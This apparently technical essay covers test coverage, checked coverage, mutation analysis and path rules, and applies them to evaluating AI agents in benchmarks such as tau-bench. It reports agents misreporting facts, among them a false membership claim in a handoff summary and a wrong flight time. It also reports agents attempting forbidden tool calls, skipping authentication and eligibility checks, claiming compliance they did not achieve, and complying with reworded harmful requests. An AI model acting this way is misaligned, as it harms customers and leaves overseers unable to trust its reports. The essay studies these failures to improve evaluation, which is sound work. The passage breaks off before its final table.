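Coverage here means the share of a program's code that its tests execute. If a developer deletes every assertion from the tests and changes nothing else, the tests still execute the same code, so coverage stays the same. But the tests can now fail only if the program crashes, so they pass even when a function returns the wrong number.

In *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2011) removed 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the assertions from the tests of seven open-source Java projects and measured how coverage changed. In one project, AspectJ, it did not change. In the others it fell somewhat, because some assertions call the program and removing them removes those calls. Coverage still fell less than the other two measures they tried, both of which depend on what the tests check.

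An agent evaluation can have the same defect. Anthropic's cyber exercises, for example, apparently had no check on whose machines the models attacked.

### Coverage criteria

A coverage criterion, which testers also call an adequacy criterion, turns a program into a list of goals, such as executing each statement. Coverage is the share of the goals that the tests meet:

coverage = goals that at least one test meets ÷ all goals

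Tests are adequate by a criterion if they meet all of its goals. The three best-known criteria are easy to compare on a few lines that add a late fee to a bill:

```
fee = 0
if late and not waived:
    fee = 10
return balance + fee
```

Statement coverage is the percentage of statements that the tests execute. A single test with a late payment and no waiver executes all four statements, so its coverage is 100%.

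Branch coverage, or decision coverage, measures how many of the possible outcomes of each decision the tests exercise. The same test reaches only 50% branch coverage because the *if* condition was never false. A second test with an on-time payment raises coverage to 100%, though neither test tries a waiver.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, requiring tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. That takes three tests here: a late payment without a waiver, an on-time payment without a waiver, and a late payment with a waiver. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software.

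Suppose the programmer typed 100 instead of 10. Tests that satisfy any of these criteria will execute the faulty line and produce a wrong bill, but none of the criteria requires a test to check the bill.

### Do tests with higher coverage find more faults?

*Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) points out that developers use coverage partly because they can measure it even when every test passes. That is when they most need to know whether the program is correct or the tests are weak, and they have no failures to judge by. Coverage would help answer that question if it predicted how many faults the tests can catch.

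Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined the relationship between coverage and effectiveness in five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random sets of tests from those each program's developers had written. The sets held 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on up to 3,000 tests, with 1,000 sets of each size per program and 31,000 in all. The researchers planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each set caught.

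Each set of tests received two scores. The raw score is the share of all planted faults that the tests caught. The normalized score is the share they caught of the faults in code they executed. For example, tests that execute half of the code and catch 80% of the faults there have a raw score of about 40%. Tests that execute 60% of the code and catch 70% of the faults there have a higher raw score, about 42%, although they catch a smaller share of the faults they execute.

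Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the correlation between coverage and these scores with Kendall's τ. If we pick two sets of tests at random, the one with higher coverage also has the higher score about 90% of the time when τ is 0.8, and about half the time when τ is 0.

Across sets of all sizes, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95 for the raw score. For the normalized score, it was between 0.50 and 0.84 in four programs and −0.35 in the fifth, a database whose tests execute a lot of code but catch few of the faults in it. But larger sets of tests tend to have higher coverage and more chances to catch a fault. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of equal size, the correlations always fell, generally to a moderate level for the raw score and a low one for the normalized score. In the date library Joda Time, τ fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. The stricter criteria predicted the scores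 no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding undertested code but is a poor target.

The study's design also hid some of the faults that weak oracles miss. The researchers excluded every planted fault that a program's complete set of tests failed to catch, assuming that these changes didn't affect behavior. In one program, this removed 35% of the faults. Some of the excluded faults probably did affect behavior, but were in code that no test executed or whose results no test checked.

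*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) reached a more favorable conclusion in the same year by studying a different question. A developer usually has one set of tests and wants to know whether it is good enough, not which of a thousand random subsets is best. The researchers therefore compared tests across 232 open-source projects. Statement coverage explained 94% of the variation in the share of planted faults that developers' tests caught, and 72% for automatically generated tests. Project size did not improve the prediction. The 94% figure probably overstates the fit, because the researchers forced the fitted line through zero, but the rank correlation was also high (τ = 0.82).

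Part of this agreement is automatic, because no test can catch a fault in a line it doesn't execute. The tools plant faults in nearly every line, so a project with little coverage is bound to score badly. Groce and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the study, warn that coverage may therefore predict planted faults better than real ones.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to comparing test sets of equal size. Developers decide what to exercise, and the number of tests follows from that. Coverage and size therefore rise together, and holding size fixed removes much of the variation in coverage that the researcher wants to study. A weaker correlation between coverage and fault detection at fixed size doesn't show that size was the real cause.

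Chen and colleagues also describe a statistical problem. Of 6,068 tests available for one program, 23 catch a particular real fault, so a random tenth of the tests will include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time. When nearly every set catches the fault, even a perfect predictor can't reach a correlation above about 0.56. This problem mainly affects a later study by Papadakis and colleagues, who predicted whether tests would catch a single fault. It affects Inozemtseva and Holmes less, because they predicted what share of many faults the tests would catch.

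Chen and colleagues added tests one at a time and kept only those that increased coverage. On 231 real faults, these tests did better than random sets of the same size. Once coverage was complete, the method could not improve detection any further, but choosing tests that caught additional planted faults continued to improve detection of the real ones.

Coverage is therefore a reasonable guide to which tests to add, at least until the tests cover everything it measures. But Inozemtseva and Holmes, like Chen and colleagues, used tests that already contained developers' checks, and neither team varied those checks as Schuler and Zeller did. The two teams' results give little reason to expect that adding scenarios to an agent evaluation will help detect misbehavior if the grader has no criterion for it.

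### Measures that take the oracle into account

Other measures try to capture how much of what the tests execute they also check. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026), in *Where Tests Fall Short*, compare some of them on a small function that puts a piece of text between an opening and a closing tag. In outline:

```
if name is empty:
    print an error
    return ""
s = "<" + name + ">"
s = s + content
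s = s + "</" + name + ">"
return s
```

The only test supplies the name "message" and the content "Hello, world!". The function should return `<message>Hello, world!</message>`, but the test checks only that the result contains `</message>`. The test executes five of the seven statements, so statement coverage is 71%.

The simplest measure is the number of assertions, which is one in this case. Maton and colleagues report that Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation between the number of assertions and the tests' ability to find faults. But some assertions catch more faults than others. If the developer added two more, checking that the result isn't empty and that it ends with `>`, the test would still pass if the function left out the content. A single assertion comparing the result with the complete expected string would catch that fault.

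Schuler and Zeller's checked coverage counts only the statements that influenced a value in an assertion:

checked coverage = executed statements that influenced a checked value ÷ all statements

Checked coverage counts only the statements that affect what an assertion checks. A tool finds them by tracing backwards from each assertion through the values and decisions that led to it, so a test without assertions has zero checked coverage. Schuler and Zeller found a real test that executed 83% of a parser's statements but had 0% checked coverage because it never checked what the parser returned. Across their seven projects, checked coverage averaged 43%, compared with 67% for statement coverage.

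However, influence is a weak requirement. When Schuler and Zeller added an assertion that the parser returned something, checked coverage rose from 0% to 65%. All five executed statements in the tag function influence the string that the test checks, so checked coverage is 71%, the same as statement coverage.

Another approach is to remove code and see whether any test notices. A method is pseudo-tested if the tests execute it but still pass when its whole body is gone. Maton and colleagues apply the idea to single statements, which they delete or give a different value:

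pseudo-tested share = executed statements whose removal makes no test fail ÷ executed statements

In the tag function, this share is three out of five. The test still passes without the check for an empty name, without the opening tag, or without the content.

Maton and colleagues tried two approaches on 30 Java classes: looking for pseudo-tested statements and measuring checked coverage. The tests caught a median of 32% of the faults planted in pseudo-tested statements. They caught a median of 76% in statements that checked coverage classified as unchecked, so many of those statements had better tests than the label suggests. Looking for pseudo-tested statements was also faster, with a median running time of 20 seconds, compared with 273 seconds for checked coverage.

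Finally, *Mind the Gap* proposes subtracting the mutation score, the share of planted faults that the tests catch, from coverage:

oracle gap = coverage − mutation score

If tests execute 90% of a module but catch only 35% of the faults planted in it (its mutation score), the gap is 55 percentage points, and the module probably needs better checks. A module with 20% coverage and a mutation score of 18% has a gap of only 2 points, but it has hardly any tests. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if coverage is high.

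### Coverage of an agent workflow

Statement coverage reveals little about an AI agent because the model's decisions are not in the code around it. The same lines of code pass a tool call from the model to the payment system whether or not the refund is justified. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) therefore takes its coverage goals, called obligations, from the structure of a multi-agent workflow.

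Their main example is an airline's customer service workflow, which OpenAI published as sample code. A triage agent receives each request and hands it to one of two specialists. The FAQ agent can look up answers to common questions, and the seat-booking agent can change a passenger's seat. Both can hand the conversation back to the triage agent. Neither specialist may use the other's tool, and the triage agent may use neither tool. This gives 13 obligations:

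| Criterion | What has to happen in at least one run | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached | Each of the three agents takes part | 3 |
| Permitted tools used | The FAQ agent looks up an answer; the seat-booking agent changes a seat | 2 |
| Handoffs taken | The triage agent hands over to each specialist, and each specialist hands back | 4 |
| Forbidden calls probed | A request tempts the triage agent to use each tool, and each specialist to use the other's tool | 4 |

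Two ordinary requests, one about baggage and one for a different seat, could meet nine of these obligations if both specialists hand the conversation back. The remaining four need requests that invite an agent to break a rule. For these, the run record must show an explicit event, such as a refusal, a blocked call or an attempt. The absence of a forbidden call isn't enough, because the agent may never have come close to making one.

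Ordinary benchmarks rarely include such requests. In a later study, *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) built a test set to imitate a benchmark that measures task success. For the airline workflow, the test set targets five of the 13 obligations (the three agents and the two permitted tools) and none of the forbidden calls.

The original study used a language model to write a test for each obligation, in the form of a customer request that didn't name the agent or tool involved. The system ran each request and checked the record for the required event. If the event was missing, the system showed the model what had happened and the model wrote another request, for up to five attempts. In ten workflows, this method produced 45 of the 65 permitted tool uses, according to the paper's detailed results (its abstract gives 54 of 75). Requests designed to provoke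 forbidden calls led to an attempted call in 23 of 248 cases. The researchers ran each evaluation only once, so these numbers could change on a second run.

The 23 attempts are actual findings of misbehavior, because this criterion has an oracle. The workflow specifies which calls are forbidden, so any attempt at one is wrong. The other three criteria have no such oracle, and one of the paper's examples shows the effect. In another workflow, a general assistant is supposed to hand over to a Spanish-speaking one if the user prefers Spanish. On the second attempt to trigger this handoff, the simulated user asked for an explanation in Spanish, and for a transfer to someone fluent if needed. The assistant answered in English and did not transfer the user. A real customer might well have complained, but the test generator treated the run as an unsuccessful request and tried again. The handoff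 took place on the fourth attempt, and the obligation then counted as met.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh write that even full structural coverage doesn't guarantee correct or safe behavior. Suppose the seat-booking agent moves the wrong passenger. The run still adds as much to coverage as a correct one would, because the right agent used a permitted tool after a proper handoff.

### Counting scenarios and risk categories

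Evaluators can also describe the breadth of an agent evaluation by counting its scenarios or the risk categories, such as fraud or privacy, that those scenarios represent. Category coverage is the share of categories on a given list that have at least one scenario.

Risk categories can include harms that don't correspond to any particular part of a workflow's structure. For example, "changes another customer's booking" can be a category even though it involves no separate agent, tool or handoff. But a scenario counts toward coverage as soon as someone writes it. If the triage agent misunderstands the request and ends the conversation before the run reaches the booking, the scenario still counts. A structural obligation counts only if the required event appears in the run record. Developers can also generate the list of obligations from the workflow, so a new tool is added to the list without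 anyone having to think of a new risk.

None of these counts depends on what the grader checks. Suppose an evaluation has ten risk categories with 50 scenarios in each, giving a category coverage of 100%. In eight categories, at least one run reaches a situation where the agent could do the harm in question, but the graders have a criterion for that harm in only five of those eight. The evaluation can therefore detect the intended kind of misbehavior in only half of its categories, however many scenarios it has. Developers could publish this 50% alongside the 100%. It would be roughly analogous to checked coverage and have the same weakness, because a criterion can exist and still be too weak to catch much misbehavior.

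### The case for testing more behavior

Broad coverage still matters because a grader can't flag misbehavior that never occurs in a run. This was part of the problem with Anthropic's pre-release audits.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study AI agents much as behavioral scientists study people and animals, by observing what the agents do, systematically changing their surroundings, and interpreting the results. They cite research on simulated walking robots in which a very simple controller that ignored its sensors performed about as well on standard benchmarks as controllers trained by machine learning. The trained controllers performed much worse when the sensor readings were noisy, while the simple one kept working.

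This is a strong argument for broader testing. The existing performance measure could already register the failure, so the researchers needed no new criterion, only a situation that would cause it.

In another of Cherep and colleagues' examples, two negotiators win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared values and the other by making threats. An evaluation that scores only the discount will rate them equally, however many negotiations it includes.

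Cherep and colleagues' proposal also addresses this problem by calling for methods to infer an agent's strategy from its actions, but someone would still have to decide whether that strategy is acceptable. A method that sorts negotiations into persuasion and intimidation only describes the agent's conduct. It becomes an oracle when someone adds the rule that intimidation is wrong. Developers choosing between new scenarios and new criteria can start by asking whether their current graders would detect the failure that worries them. If so, more scenarios may be all they need.

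### What a coverage figure supports

Low coverage supports a firmer conclusion than high coverage. If no run has exercised some part of a workflow, the evaluation can't have found misbehavior that occurs only there. Groce and colleagues quote a common saying among testers that coverage is "necessary but not sufficient to expose bugs."

If a developer reports that tests of the airline workflow met all 13 obligations, a reader can conclude that each agent took part, each permitted tool use and handoff happened at least once, and the tests produced explicit evidence about each forbidden call. That evidence may be good or bad news, because under the paper's definition either a refusal or an attempted call can meet the obligation. In the paper's experiments, only attempts counted. The reader therefore needs to know which happened.

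The coverage figure doesn't show that the agents acted correctly in those runs. It also doesn't show that they would do the same thing again, since one run is enough to meet an obligation and an agent's behavior varies between runs. The figure covers only the obligations on the list, and in this case none of them concerns whose seat the agent changes.

Higher coverage can still be a reason to prefer one evaluation to another, provided both use the same graders and the one with higher coverage exercises everything the other does and more.

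## Graders that check the result and rules that check the path

An evaluator can find out whether an agent changed the right passenger's seat by looking in the airline's database after the run. An end-state grader automates this check. It takes little effort to run and lets agents work in different ways, but it passes any misconduct that leaves the final state correct, so catching such misconduct requires criteria for the path the agent took.

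### How τ-bench grades a run

The best-known end-state grader belongs to τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change a database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The task's author writes instructions for the simulated customer, worded so that only one outcome is correct. The author also writes a reference solution, which lists the tool calls that produce this outcome.
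2. The agent talks to the customer and makes its own tool calls, which change a copy of the database.
3. The grader replays the reference solution on a fresh copy, a step that contained a bug in the benchmark audited by *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*.
4. The grader compares the two databases. The action score is 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise.
5. The grader searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as a price. The output score is 1 if they are all there and 0 otherwise.

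The final score is the product of the two:

r = r_action × r_output

An agent that issues the refund without checking eligibility still gets full marks. The check only reads from the database, so both copies still match if the agent skips it, and the run scores 1 × 1 = 1.

The grader does catch the same fault when it costs money. In 25 of Mohammadi's 50 runs with a skipped check, the order carried a restocking fee, but the agent refunded the full price. A database comparison would flag those 25 runs and pass the rest.

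Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run with a full score can still break the policy, for instance by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation. The benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), offers more criteria, including action matching, which requires every call in the reference solution to appear in the run. Action matching would catch the missing eligibility check if the reference solution included that check. But each task uses only some of the criteria, and the telecom tasks check only conditions on the final state. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the final state alone is still the standard basis for reporting τ-bench results.

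Because the comparison covers the whole database, it also catches changes that nobody thought to forbid, such as the cancellation of a second order.

### Corrupt successes

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often τ-bench's successes hide misconduct. They call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the correct final state but violates the required procedure on the way. Three models worked through the retail and airline tasks four times each. GPT-5 then read each full run record, along with the policy and the task's reference information, and judged six things:

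- Policy compliance: the agent's actions followed the policy.
- Policy faithfulness: the agent described the policy correctly.
- Execution consistency: the agent did what it claimed to have done.
- Data faithfulness: the agent reported the tools' results correctly.
- Intent adherence: the agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
- Question fulfillment: the agent answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

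Each measure *I* is 1 if the run meets it and 0 if not. The gated success *U′* multiplies all six by the benchmark's own verdict *U*:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

A single violation therefore turns a success into a failure. The last column of the table gives the share of original successes that become failures this way.

| Model and domain | Original success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes |
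|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The gate also changes the ranking. In retail, Mistral's model beats Kimi by the original measure and loses to it by the gated one.

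Many of the violations are false statements. In one airline task, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred the case to a human colleague and wrote in the handoff summary that she was a Gold member. The run got full marks because the correct outcome was an unchanged database, but the colleague might well have granted her compensation she wasn't entitled to. In another task, Kimi rebooked a customer on the right flight but told him it left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 11 p.m.

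Cao and colleagues reviewed by hand all 131 corrupt successes that GPT-5 flagged in the airline domain and confirmed 124. This supports the flags, but the review covered only flagged runs, so it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have biased the results in its favor.

### Which violations matter

The gate treats every violation as equally serious, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Differences in seriousness matter a great deal in the results of AgentPex, a tool that Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) applied to τ²-bench in *Willful Disobedience*. AgentPex uses a language model to extract explicit rules from an agent's instructions and then checks run records against them. For one airline run, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about its workflow.

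Among 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect τ²-bench score, AgentPex found at least one violation in 48, or 83%. But most of the violations it found in Claude's runs were breaches of format. Of 723 violations, including those in failed runs, 449 were messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call. The instructions forbid this, but it seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

OpenAI's o4-mini never committed that breach, and it scored 81 out of 100 for following workflow rules, against 59 for Claude. Anyone choosing the safer agent by that score would have picked o4-mini, but it was the only model that changed accounts without first authenticating the customer. AgentPex found seven cases of this failure, which might let an impostor into an account.

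One way to sort violations is by whether the same conduct could harm another customer. By that test, skipping authentication or an eligibility check is dangerous even in a run where nothing went wrong, while sending a message in the wrong format is not. Some cases are less clear. AgentPex flagged 11 calculations that Claude did in its reply instead of with the required calculator. One of them, $248 + $259 = $507, is correct, but doing arithmetic this way could eventually produce a wrong bill.

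*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts skipped checks separately. Among runs that passed τ²-bench, it measures the share of the agent's database changes that lacked an earlier lookup required by the policy. For a standard agent, the share was 25.4% in the airline domain and 47.6% in retail. *LEANGUARD* (2026) used a language model to look for tool calls that broke the policy and found one in 9.7% of τ²-bench runs, passing and failing ones together. The studies used different criteria and different models, so their figures can't be compared directly. A reader who sees only "83% of perfect runs contained violations" can't tell whether those violations were as serious as fraud or as minor as formatting errors.

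### Rules for the path

A specified oracle for the path is a set of written rules that the run record is checked against. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that such rules require an explicit event model, which defines the events a record can contain. For the refund desk, these events would include "the eligibility check for this order returned a yes" and "the agent refunded this amount on this order."

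A precondition is something that must be true when the agent acts. An ordering rule requires only that one event come before another. If an agent checks whether a purchase is eligible for a refund, learns that it isn't, and refunds it anyway, it has followed the rule that the check come before the refund but violated the precondition that the purchase be eligible. A permission list names the tools, arguments or targets the agent may use, and using anything else is a violation.

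Evaluators can also require that nothing outside the task change. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a rule that checked the agent's write commands rejected an openly submitted extra write in all nine runs. In other test cases, the extra change came from a trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically, so the submitted commands looked normal. To catch such changes, a grader has to compare the data before and after the run. That comparison will still miss an agent that looks up another customer's address, because reading data doesn't change it.

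Here are three rules for the refund agent and one for the cybersecurity exercises:

| Rule | A run breaks it if | Information needed from outside the run record |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility before refund | The agent refunds an order for which no earlier check returned "eligible" | The procedure that requires the check |
| Correct total | All refunds on an order, including those from earlier runs, add up to a different amount than the one authorized | The price, the refund history and the policy in force that day |
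| No other changes | Anything differs after the run except this customer's refund, balance and order status | Copies of the database from before and after, and the customer's verified identity |
| Exercise machines only | The agent connects to an address that isn't part of the exercise | The exact list of addresses, and the network's own log |

The eligibility rule flags the refund that τ-bench's method would pass. If the agent refunds order *o* at step *i*, the check of *o* must have returned "eligible" at some step *j* < *i*. The grader has to read that result from the tool's output, because an agent's own account is unreliable. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work from long company handbooks, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook.

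The second rule adds up the refunds because a rule about single steps can miss a violation spread over several. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check and still break the policy as a whole. For example, two $60 refunds are each within a limit of $100 per refund, but together they overpay a customer who was owed $60.

In a live company, unlike in a test, employees and other customers change the database while the agent works, so the grader would need a log of who made each change to apply the third rule. The fourth rule relies on the network's log because a script written by the agent may open connections that never appear in the agent's commands. This rule would flag an upload to a public package registry as well as a login to a stranger's server.

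Such rules are most useful where the tools don't enforce the policy. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that τ²-bench's airline tools carry out well-formed calls even when the policy forbids them. With one inexpensive model, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error. Rules that blocked forbidden calls before execution helped in the airline domain but added little in the retail domain, where the tools already enforce their preconditions.

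### Deriving criteria from documents

Evaluators can derive rules from a written policy instead of inventing them. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes how a language model turned τ²-bench's airline policy into 16 rules that forbid particular changes. The rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. But the model had left out the rule that customers can't pay for a flight change with a travel certificate. A grader using these rules would miss every violation of that rule, and the results wouldn't reveal the omission.

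Criteria can also come from a developer's public safety claims. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) presents LEST, a method that starts from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's behavior and risks. LEST tests replies to single prompts, not agents' actions, but its approach to criteria would also work for agents.

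The researchers examined the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found 56 claims about self-harm, violent content and bias. Outsiders could test 29 of them by prompting the model. Most of the rest concerned internal behavior or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. The researchers then checked which of 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, an existing benchmark, would provide evidence about each claim. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had at least one suitable request, although the requests came from the same three areas as the claims.

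They also had to choose a criterion for each claim. Refusal suits a claim that the model declines harmful requests. Another claim in their sample says that models occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, and refusal doesn't suit that one because compliance would confirm the claim. Refusal was the right criterion for 11 claims, nine of which had a suitable request.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The researchers then tried 1,836 reworded versions. Automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but seemed to comply with a reworded version. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them. In 159 of the 312, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in many others the model hadn't really complied. The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims.

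That is a high share, but the match between claim and test is sometimes loose. One of the six claims, that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs," comes from a report on a question-answering test for bias. The counterexample is a list of slurs the model provided on request. Whether this contradicts the claim depends on how far one extends it beyond the original test. The reviewers agreed only moderately on when refusal was the right criterion. Moshood and colleagues report finding no counterexample for the three remaining claims, but don't call them verified. The method can also test only claims that a developer has made.

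### Are partial rules worth having?

The main objection to rules is that they catch only what somebody anticipated, as Bolton says of programmed checks. All four rules in the table would pass the run with the false Gold membership, because the agent made permitted calls and changed nothing in the database.

Rules also flag legitimate departures from the expected path. Mohammadi added a rule that required the refund procedure's tools in a fixed order. It caught all 50 wrong tool calls that his eight rules had missed, but it also flagged 27 of 47 live agent runs that had passed the eight rules. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but correct path. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) gives a small example of an agent that is allowed only to look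 up a product directly, but searches the catalog first and returns the correct description. The workflow's owner has to decide whether the search was acceptable, because the answer alone doesn't settle it.

End-state graders have the same problem. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow her to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered to book her a new flight, which the policy permits. She accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could book it. The run passed only because of this, since a completed booking would have changed the database and the grader would have failed the run.

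The best reply to the objection is to write rules only about the dangerous step. The eligibility rule, for example, doesn't limit how often the agent looks up the order or what else it does before the refund. Mohammadi's eight rules, most of which are of this kind, caught 200 of 300 planted faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Those runs followed a script, though, and a live agent would probably cause some false alarms.

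Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs. A checker that catches two thirds of faults would find about 67 of them. The checker raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, so it might also flag as many as 360 good runs. A small team could review all of these. If the fixed-order rule's 27 flags were all false alarms, the same rate would produce about 5,700 false alarms, and people would soon stop reading the reports. With no rule, the evaluators would have no flagged runs to review, and all 100 bad runs could pass.

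## Planting faults to measure the tests

A developer can't learn from past evaluations what share of misbehavior a checker catches, because nobody has a list of what it missed. Mohammadi could report that his eight rules caught two thirds of the faults only because he had planted the faults himself. Software testers call this method mutation analysis and have used it since DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978).

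### Mutants, kills and scores

A mutation tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change. Each copy is called a mutant, and the rule for making the change is called a mutation operator. Typical operators replace a constant, swap one arithmetic or comparison sign for another, or delete a statement. The tool then runs the same tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if its result on the mutant differs from its result on the original program.

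The late-fee program used earlier to illustrate coverage works as an example here too:

```
fee = 0
if late and not waived:
    fee = 10
return balance + fee
```

Suppose it has two tests, one for a late payment and one for an on-time payment, both with a balance of 50 and no waiver. Each test compares the bill with the correct amount. The table shows what five mutants return.

| Change | Late payment (correct bill: 60) | On-time payment (correct bill: 50) | Result |
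|---|---|---|---|
| `fee = 10` becomes `fee = 0` | 50 | 50 | Killed |
| `balance + fee` becomes `balance - fee` | 40 | 50 | Killed |
| `and` becomes `or` | 60 | 60 | Killed |
| `and not waived` disappears | 60 | 50 | Survives |
| `fee = 10` becomes `fee = fee + 10` | 60 | 50 | Equivalent |

The fourth mutant survives because neither test includes a waiver. A third test with a late payment and a waiver would kill it. No test could kill the last mutant, because the fee is always 0 before that line, so adding 10 has the same effect as setting it to 10. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and leave it out of the score:

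mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The two tests therefore score 3 ÷ (5 − 1), or 75%, although their branch coverage is 100%. If they checked only that the bill isn't negative, their coverage would still be 100%, but all the mutants would survive and the score would be 0. Unlike coverage, the mutation score depends on what the tests check.

Equivalent mutants make the score hard to calculate exactly. No program can identify all of them, so somebody has to examine the survivors by hand or accept a score that is too low. Researchers also disagree about whether to count mutants in code that no test executes, so two published scores are comparable only if both teams counted the same way. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), one score is 26% with the unexecuted mutants and 41% without them.

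### Where the fault has to show

Testers also use different definitions of a kill. One mutant of the late-fee program sets the fee to 5 in the first line. In the late-payment test, the program then overwrites the 5 with 10 and returns the correct bill. Under weak mutation testing, this is a kill because the changed line produced a wrong internal value. Strong mutation testing requires a different output, so the late-payment test doesn't kill the mutant. The on-time test does, because the bill is 55 when it should be 50.

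In RIPR terms, a weak kill requires reachability and infection, and a strong kill also requires propagation. Whether a strong kill requires revealability too depends on how the researchers compare the mutant with the original program. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, define a kill as a difference in the program's observable output. By this definition, a bill of 55 is a kill even if the test checks only that the bill isn't negative. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, count a mutant as detected only if the test itself fails, through an assertion or an exception.

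Only the stricter definition measures the oracle. In an agent evaluation, this means a planted fault counts as caught only if the evaluation's own grader flags the run. It is not enough that a researcher can see a difference by comparing the records.

### Competent programmers and coupled faults

Real faults are often larger than one changed sign, so testers need grounds to believe that tests with a high mutation score will also catch these larger faults. The founders of the method gave two reasons.

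Ideally, testers would have a finite set of inputs *D* such that any program that is correct on *D* is correct on every input. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, require this only for programs that are not "pathological," meaning those written by a competent programmer who understood the task. They assume that such a program, even if wrong, is close to a correct one. The tests then have to rule out only wrong programs that are close to correct ones, and the mutants are a sample of those.

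The other assumption is the coupling effect. DeMillo and colleagues observed that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones. For example, the test with a waiver kills a mutant that is missing one condition. It would also fail if a programmer who had never heard of waivers had designed the whole billing system without them.

Both assumptions are about how people make mistakes, so they carry over fairly well to the parts of an agent that people write, such as its instructions, its permissions and its connections to other agents. Two studies from November 2026 plant faults in those parts.

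### Faults in multi-agent workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh, whose coverage criteria turn a workflow into a list of obligations, also defined fourteen operators that change one element of a workflow at a time:

| What changes | Operators |
|---|---|
| Handoffs between agents | Remove one, redirect it to another agent, reverse it, or add one that shouldn't exist |
| Tools | Take away a permitted tool, replace it with another, make it return errors or malformed data, or rename it |
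| Restrictions | Permit a forbidden call, forbid a permitted one, or delete a restriction |
| Agents and instructions | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or delete an agent's instructions |

The small airline workflow with three agents and two tools yielded 35 mutants. Ten workflows together yielded 1,873. The researchers tested 1,084 of these in 29,601 runs, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agents' model.

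Three kill criteria determine whether a test has detected a planted fault. The coordination criterion compares which tools the agents used, which handoffs they made and which forbidden calls the system blocked. The outcome criterion compares the order of the steps and whether the agent completed the task or said it couldn't. The safety criterion checks for a successful call to a tool that the original workflow forbids.

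Agents vary from run to run, so a single difference is weak evidence. The researchers ran each test three times on each version and required at least two of the mutant's three runs to meet the criterion. This reduces accidental kills but doesn't eliminate them. If an unchanged agent departs from its usual behavior in 20% of runs, at least two of three runs will do so about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104).

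Four test suites ran against the planted faults. The smoke-test suite imitates a developer's quick check by testing the agents within two handoffs of the first one, and their permitted tools. The random suite tests a tenth of the workflow's obligations. The task-success suite checks that each agent takes part and, if it has tools, uses one of them. The reference suite tests every obligation and, for each forbidden call, includes a request designed to elicit that call. The table shows the mutation scores, with the number of killable mutants in the column headings.

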